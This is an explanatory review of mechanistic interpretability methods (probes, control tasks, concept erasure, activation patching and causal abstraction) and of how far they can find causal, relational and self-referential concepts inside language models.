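# Finding causal, relational and self-referential concepts inside language models: what interpretability methods show and where they stop

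## What it would take to find such a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field mostly study large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the training procedure, but training produces the model's mechanisms, and a model can work well without anyone understanding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study these mechanisms. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

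Results have been clearest for concepts that name a thing or a topic. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

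Many concepts are causal, relational or self-referential rather than labels of this sort. "The frost killed the crop" is about a cause and its effect. "Ana lent Ben the car" is about a relation in which it matters who lent the car and who borrowed it. When a chatbot outputs "I was trained to answer questions", the sentence is about the system that produced it. To understand why these concepts are harder to find, we need to know what can be searched inside a model.

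### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. For example, after the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

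The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, which alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and each layer adds to this vector in turn. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

Attention layers consist of attention heads, the only components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The weights add up to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current residual stream. For instance, a head at "Orleans" can bring in information from "New".

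An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, suppresses the weak entries, and compresses the result to the original length before adding it to the stream. Much of a model's recall of facts happens in these layers. For example, when the vector contains the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the layer adds the pattern for San Francisco. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts these scores into probabilities.

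An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Researchers can record every entry exactly and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find this a peculiar situation for a science, since its practitioners know all of the arithmetic and still cannot explain the model's behaviour.

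In models of this design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Ana" in "Ana lent Ben the car" therefore contains nothing about Ben or lending. If the model represents who lent to whom, it does so at a later token.

### Concepts as directions

Most searches rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of a model's activations. The farther an activation lies along this direction, the more strongly the text involves the concept.

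*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version is false because GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim.

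A failed search for a concept may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong variable. One group studied a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. They used linear probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, to predict whether each stone was black or white, and got only 62 to 75 per cent right. When they used the probes to predict instead whether each stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

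A model also needs many more features than its activations have entries. It can store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. High-dimensional space has room for many such directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually lie within a degree or two of a right angle. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes another seem slightly active too.

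Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose an activation x is a sum of m features, where each feature i has a strength zᵢ and a direction aᵢ:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

To read feature i, one multiplies x by a reading vector bᵢ:

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the wanted value, provided that bᵢ·aᵢ is close to one, and the rest is interference. If at most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k, then the interference stays below ε. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Non-linear decoding needs only about k log(m/k). Ten times as many simultaneous features therefore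 need roughly a hundred times the dimensions with linear decoding, but only about ten times with non-linear decoding.

A model can store a feature as a direction that no linear probe reads accurately, so a poor probe result does not prove that the feature is absent. The vector that reads a feature can also point in a different direction from the vector that stores it.

If the activation for "Ana lent Ben the car" were just the sum of features for Ana, Ben, lending and a car, then "Ben lent Ana the car" would produce the same activation. To tell the two sentences apart, the model would need a way to link each name to its role, such as a feature for Ana as lender. Researchers call this link "binding".

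### Causal, relational and self-referential concepts

A causal concept is a representation of cause and effect in the world or in a text. A representation of "the frost killed the crop" must have a direction, from frost to crop. Features for frost and for dead plants being active together is not enough, since they would also be active for a text that merely mentions both. The representation must also support predictions about changes, such as that covering the field would have saved the crop, and that killing the crop with weedkiller would not have brought on a frost.

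A relational concept has roles, and its meaning changes when the things filling them are swapped. Word order doesn't reliably show which role each thing fills. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, give the example of a tiger that punches a panther. The tiger comes first in the active sentence and the panther comes first in the passive one, but the tiger throws the punch in both. A relational representation must stay the same when the sentence is reworded this way and change when the animals switch roles.

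A self-referential concept is a model's representation of itself. The sentence "I was trained to answer questions" is hard to interpret because a model could produce it from general knowledge about chatbots, or as an actor speaks a line. What makes a concept about this particular model depends on which of three things the model represents.

A model's concept of itself could refer to the assistant it presents to users, which has a name, a maker and a character. The model can describe this assistant correctly without inspecting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design of language models, simply because it was trained to.

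Another is the model's own abilities and habits. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this by comparing a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it knows enough to answer a question with whether it then answers correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews related findings, including that models fine-tuned on insecure computer code can state, "The code I write is insecure". A model could do well on such tests without self-knowledge, because questions about obscure subjects are hard for every model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. Some features separate names a model knows from names it does not, and changing these features changes how often the model invents facts. But models predict their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of words is, no better than they predict another model's.

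The most demanding case is access to the model's present state, such as which concept is active in it. Lindsey requires a report of that state to be accurate and to depend causally on the state. This dependence must run inside the network, so that the model could not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in the state before it reports it, and Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition. Researchers also ask, more broadly, whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the evidence mixed. One fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they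 matched other models' word probabilities.

### Two meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" also describes a type of experiment, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the "mechanistic" in mechanistic interpretability to "causal mechanism", a function by which some variables determine others. Here, the variables are activations and outputs. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. Researchers can do this with any concept. They did it with the Golden Gate Bridge, which is not a causal concept, when they forced its pattern upwards. They can also train a probe to recognise sentences about causes without intervening.

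The literature's use of the word "causal" adds to the confusion. Lee and colleagues discuss a "causal" version of the linear representation hypothesis, where "causal" refers to changing one concept while leaving others alone. Their examples are gender, translation from English to French, and the capitals of countries.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

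| Rung | Question about the crop | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do crops tend to die when there is frost? | Do certain activations occur together with refusals? |
| Intervention | Does protecting fields from frost save crops? | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Would this crop have lived if last night had been mild? | Would the change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? |

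A causal concept inside a model has to support answers to the questions about the crop, whereas researchers answer the questions about the model when studying any concept.

### Four standards of evidence

Philosophers have proposed tests for when an activation represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the activation carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that it be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein, writing about beliefs, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, and treat each as a matter of degree. For the harder concepts, four standards cover most of these requirements: whether a representation is readable, used, structured and general.

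Information is readable if a probe can decode it from the model's activations. For "Ana lent Ben the car", a probe at the end of the sentence would have to output Ana as the lender. Success would be weak evidence for the concept, because the probe may be detecting only that Ana's name comes first, and the rest of the network may not use the information the probe decodes.

To show that the model uses the information, researchers must change it and see behaviour change as predicted. They could take an activation from a run on "Ben lent Ana the car" and put it into the original run, a technique called activation patching. If the model then has to name the person who should return the car, its answer should switch from Ben to Ana. This is the kind of error Harding has in mind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the capacity for error should not be a criterion, because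 misrepresentation does not by itself explain a failure. On either view, the experiment still tests whether the model uses the information.

A feature for lending in general could pass both tests without being structured, because it would be equally active whoever lent the car. A structured representation distinguishes lender from borrower. Denning and colleagues looked for this structure in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, four models from 2018 to 2023. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive paraphrase and with a version in which the two people had traded roles. In all four models, the activations for the original were closer to those for the reversed sentence than to those for the paraphrase. Human readers judged the paraphrase to be more similar to the original.

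A representation is general if it holds for new cases, which here means new names, verbs and sentence patterns. Denning and colleagues tested for this with sentences like "the man gave the woman the milk" in twelve grammatical forms. They trained classifiers on ten forms to detect whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested them on the other two. Classifiers that used the models' layer activations mostly scored below 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy at the best layer, in GPT-2, ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which forms the researchers held out, so its high scores did not generalise. Classifiers that used the weights of one attention head in BERT scored 79 per cent, and the result was stable across forms. That head's weights carry role information that is readable, structured and fairly general. Denning and colleagues did not intervene on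 the head, so it is unknown whether BERT uses this information.

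## Probes: reading a property from activations

Denning and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to detect who gave what to whom. Researchers usually train a probe as the first test of whether information is readable from a model's activations, because doing so takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural, which it needs in order to continue with "are". They collect many such openings and label each one 1 if its subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. They run the model on every opening and record the activation h at one layer and one position, here the last word. Then they fit a logistic regression, which turns each activation into a probability:

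p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w has one weight for each entry of the activation, and b is a single number. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. If w·h + b is 2 for a new opening, then p is 0.88 and the probe outputs "plural". The researchers then measure accuracy on openings held out of training. They need held-out openings because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

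Since w is a direction, a linear probe tests whether the property corresponds to a direction. A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, can also detect more complicated patterns, such as whether exactly one of two features is active.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT that scored 94 per cent on types of names and 92 per cent on broad part-of-speech categories. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 86 per cent on types of names but 32 per cent on parts of speech.

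### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. The probe may have memorised that label for the word, and would then also label "walk" as a verb in "a long walk", where it is a noun.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurately a probe can predict tags by memorising them. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

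On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. An MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

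Some studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead. A probe should then score near chance on new examples, so this control catches faults in the experiment but doesn't measure how well the probe memorises words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, but other papers have questioned the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task for every word in the training set, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. At best, high selectivity rules out only the alternative explanation that the probe has memorised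 individual words.

### Readable information that the model does not use

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. This task doesn't require b², but a linear probe decoded b² with 100 per cent accuracy, because the activation determines b and b determines b². Their method, circuit probing, looks for a subset of a layer's weights whose outputs cluster by the variable's value. It scored 54.9 per cent on b², where chance was 50 per cent.

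To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They train a linear probe and delete the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every text, so this probe can't distinguish the texts. Other directions may contain the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited activations, delete its direction too, and repeat this until no new probe does better than guessing the most common label. They then pass the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

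These are their results for four properties, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words predicted before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Types of names | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
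| Type of grammatical link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe could easily read the start of a phrase from BERT's activations, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting the part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical links as important, but this evidence is weaker because deleting them removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions was almost as damaging. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

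The result for phrases also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, deleting information about where phrases start lowered its score by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random deletion did. Layers before the deletion may also use phrase boundaries.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds of deletion with a single formula. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations for every label have the same average. The formula makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Applying it at every layer in turn is called concept scrubbing. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a later layer might still make nonlinear use of the information that remains.

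Erasure can mislead in both directions. When Lepori and colleagues erased b² from their model, its accuracy fell even though it doesn't use b², because erasing everything that reveals b² also erases b, which the model needs. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing the features that should determine the answer, or even the answer label itself, left performance mostly unaffected, probably because the procedure removed too little information.

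### Edits that fool only the probe

Researchers can also change information instead of deleting it. The counterfactual embeddings method freezes a probe and adjusts an activation until the probe outputs a different value. Lepori and colleagues tried this on a model that computes a² − b², again taking the remainder after division by 113. If an edit changes the value of a² that the model uses to 25, the model should output the remainder for 25 − b².

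The edits changed the linear probes' output every time, but the model gave the predicted answer only about 1 per cent of the time. The model does use a², however, because it gave the predicted answer 98 per cent of the time under a different technique, which searches for the part of an activation that plays the role of a² and replaces its value. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edited activations acted as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong output, and that the edits left the activations unusable by the rest of the model.

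Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, argue that the boundary a probe learns between singular and plural need not match the way the model uses grammatical number. Instead of using a probe, they change the activation in whatever direction raises the score of "are" over "is". This changes the verb more reliably than probe-based edits do. But at the last layer the direction depends only on the unembedding vectors for the two words, so changing the verb by editing that layer doesn't prove that the model's representation of the subject has changed.

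### Reading and use during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked how well properties could be read from activations during training and how much the models used those properties. The study covered six models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight checkpoints of each model, saved between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, on four kinds of task involving contrasts between answer formats.

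Xun measured how well a probe could identify the right answer from the activations, and how well the model's own output identified it. Both scores are AUROCs, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xun also added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of adding random directions.

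At step 1,000, the probes scored at least 0.990 in every model, while the 12-billion-parameter model's output scored 0.524. Its output passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, 142,000 steps later, and the 1-billion-parameter model's output never scored above 0.711. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was no longer detectable by step 16,000.

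According to the study's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal". The probe could clearly read the property before the model's output reflected it, but the study did not observe the representations becoming causal, because steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect at the final checkpoint. The model may use the same information along another direction, as Lepori and colleagues' model did. The tasks are also narrow, and a probe that is nearly perfect while the output is near chance may be detecting differences in the prompts' format. Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, and rated the replication weak.

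### Making a probe distinguish the right thing

Before testing whether a model uses a concept, researchers need to know that their probe detects that concept. Word cues are a serious problem when the concept is a relation. Denning and colleagues describe a shortcut for telling whether "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event. If the people appear in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by", the events match. A probe could apply this rule even if the activations never linked the lawyer to the role of rescuer. Denning and colleagues designed their twelve sentence forms to prevent this, since no single rule of this kind works for all of them.

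Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found another shortcut, in probes for grammatical links such as the one between a verb and its subject. These probes learn a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

In tests on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and BERT, the probes tended to link words simply because they were close together. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the verb came three words after its subject. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the nearby noun "cat" caused errors. An average score on ordinary text can hide this problem because many grammatical links join neighbouring words. The probes still found links much better than a method based on distances between the raw activations, so they had detected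 some grammatical structure.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes for grammatical sentences merely detect probable ones. When sentence probability favored the wrong answer, the probes' accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points, which suggests that they rely little on probability.

Researchers can test a probe for a causal concept by swapping cause and effect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) pair each question about whether one thing causes another with its reverse, and require the probe's answer to reverse too. They keep each pair together in either the training or the test data, so that the probe can't get a test answer from having been trained on the reverse question.

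A probe for the model itself must distinguish it from other speakers. If researchers compared the assistant's messages with users' messages, a probe could succeed by detecting that users ask questions and assistants answer them. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message (which normally contains the operator's instructions), so that only the marker naming the speaker differs. Comparing the user and system versions shows how much any change of speaker affects the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two.

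Li and colleagues then tested whether models use this difference. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. In each layer, the researchers found the eight directions along which assistant and user messages differed most, and replaced each assistant message's values along those directions with the values for the same text in a user message. Across seven setups of six models, this reduced the rate of "you" to at most 0.07, while the same edit along random directions changed it by at most 0.15. The models therefore use this difference to answer the question, but it concerns a message's role in the conversation, and a model can answer "you" about text it never wrote.

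## Activation patching: testing whether information is used

Activation patching is the standard test of whether a model uses a piece of information. Li and colleagues used a form of it when they replaced part of an assistant message's activations with the values from a user message, and the models stopped answering "you".

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the clean run, researchers give the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it outputs "Paris", and they save its activations. In the corrupted run, they give it "The Colosseum is in", and it outputs "Rome". In the patched run, they use the Colosseum prompt again but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run, and the later layers compute from the replaced activation and the unchanged ones. If the model now outputs "Paris",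 the patched activation contains information about the landmark that the model uses to name the city.

Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a finer measure. The score a model gives a possible next token is called its logit. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is positive when the model prefers "Paris". The normalised effect of a patch is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

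If this logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome", and it exceeds 1 if the patch raises the logit difference above its clean value. Researchers repeat the measurement for every layer, position or component of interest and average it over many pairs of prompts.

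Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation finds the parts that represent the language. Neither pair finds the parts that represent that the question is about a location, because that is the same in both prompts.

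Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name, using factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise disturbs the model's mechanisms by producing activations unlike any it normally computes, and they recommend swapping names.

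### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

The Eiffel Tower experiment restores a behaviour by copying a clean activation into a corrupted run. Researchers can also disrupt a behaviour by copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to explain why these two methods can give different results.

If a component C gives the right output only when components A and B are both right, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong. Disrupting A alone in an intact run does break it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, but disrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. Restoring therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient when everything else is corrupted, and disrupting tests whether it is necessary when everything else is intact.

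Restoring a component can also hide its dependence on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back the answer because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Disrupting the parts one at a time shows that the circuit also needs the head.

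The size of the patch matters too. The residual stream at one layer and position contains everything the model has computed there so far, so replacing all of it gives a strong but unspecific result. Researchers usually start with patches of this size, then narrow them to the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, a single neuron, or one direction in activation space. In path patching, they change only what one component receives from another, which can show whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B only amplifies the result.

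### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch requires its own run of the model, and a large model can have tens of thousands of neurons in a single layer. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches together. Let F be the logit difference, a the original activation and a′ its replacement. The gradient g gives the rate at which F changes as each entry of a changes slightly. The estimated effect is then:

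F(a′) − F(a) ≈ g · (a′ − a)

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives g for every component. For an activation with two entries, if g is (0.5, −1) and the replacement changes the entries by 2 and 0.5, the estimate is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

This is a first-order approximation. It treats F as a straight line, so it fails where F curves. For example, when an attention head gives almost all its weight to one word, a slight change to its query hardly alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query could still direct the head to a different word. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components, and modified the method to reduce both.

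The errors also follow a pattern that helps researchers correct them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error in a test on GPT-2, and that many errors on a single prompt had the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error of the sample's estimates, and correct all the other estimates by this amount. They use the rest of their computing budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the whole budget on the components with the largest estimates. A claim about a particular component still needs an exact patch, because the corrected values are only estimates.

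### Self-repair after ablation

An exact patch can also underestimate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, removing its normal contribution by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

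They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer while all other layers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change in that score when the later layers recompute their outputs after the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

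The later layers were making up for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. When layers in the middle of the network were ablated, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the increase in other attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Its cause remains unknown. Researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the effect appeared in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

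If disrupting an activation has little effect, the model may still normally use that activation, because other components can compensate for the disruption. This compensation is incomplete, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that 30 per cent of a large effect is usually still visible. To limit the problem, researchers can also measure the component's direct effect, or restore the component in a corrupted run, where the backup components don't have the correct information.

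### Comparing a network with a hypothesis

Patching an activation can show that it affects the model's output without showing which concept it represents. To test for a specific concept, researchers can use causal abstraction. They write their hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables, then check whether changing a variable in the causal model has the same effect as changing the matching activation in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where very many small variables interact.

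Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows how this works. A network receives four items. It must answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis is that it first computes two variables:

- L: whether items 1 and 2 match
- R: whether items 3 and 4 match

It then answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

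For the input A A B C, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, L is false and R is true, so the answer is again "no". If we run the hypothesis on the first input but give L its value from the second, L and R are both false, and the answer becomes "yes".

The researchers make the same exchange in the network. They run it on the first input and replace the activation that supposedly represents L with its value from the second input. If the network outputs "yes", this matches the hypothesis's prediction. The network can't simply have copied the second input's answer, which was "no". This exchange is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which the network's output matches the prediction.

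For "Ana lent Ben the car", the variables would be lender and borrower. Replacing only the representation of the lender with one from another sentence should change the model's answer about who lent the car, but not its answer about who borrowed it. This result would show that the representation is structured and that the model uses it.

To run such a test, researchers must know which part of the activation to exchange. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. In the simplest case it looks for one direction d of length one. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activation is:

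h′ = h₁ + (d·h₂ − d·h₁) d

The patch gives h₁ the value that h₂ has along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Researchers start with an arbitrary direction, apply the patch to many pairs of inputs, and adjust d, but not the network's weights, until the network's answers match those predicted by the hypothesis as often as possible. If one direction isn't enough to represent a variable, they can use several. They then measure how often the answers match on new pairs.

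### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Since the search keeps whatever direction produces the right answers, it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is:

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

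Only unit 3 transmits x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero.

If the input is 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1). If we then patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, the units hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly even though it doesn't change unit 3, because the difference in unit 1 between the two inputs moves unit 2 to a value it never takes in a normal run.

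Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction representing this position, both in that MLP and in the residual stream after it. A successful patch should make the model prefer "John". They measured how much of the original logit difference in favour of "Mary" each patch removed, so that anything above 100 per cent reverses the average preference:

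| What they replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

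When Makelov and colleagues replaced the whole MLP activation, the original answer became slightly stronger, but replacing the activation only along one direction removed almost half the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when they dropped the part of the direction that the following weights ignore, as expected if that part was activating a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they conclude that it does represent the position.

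Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, a result they would count as a failure to find anything. Their own searches in Alpaca, another language model, reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so shifting half the logit difference matters even if the answer stays the same.

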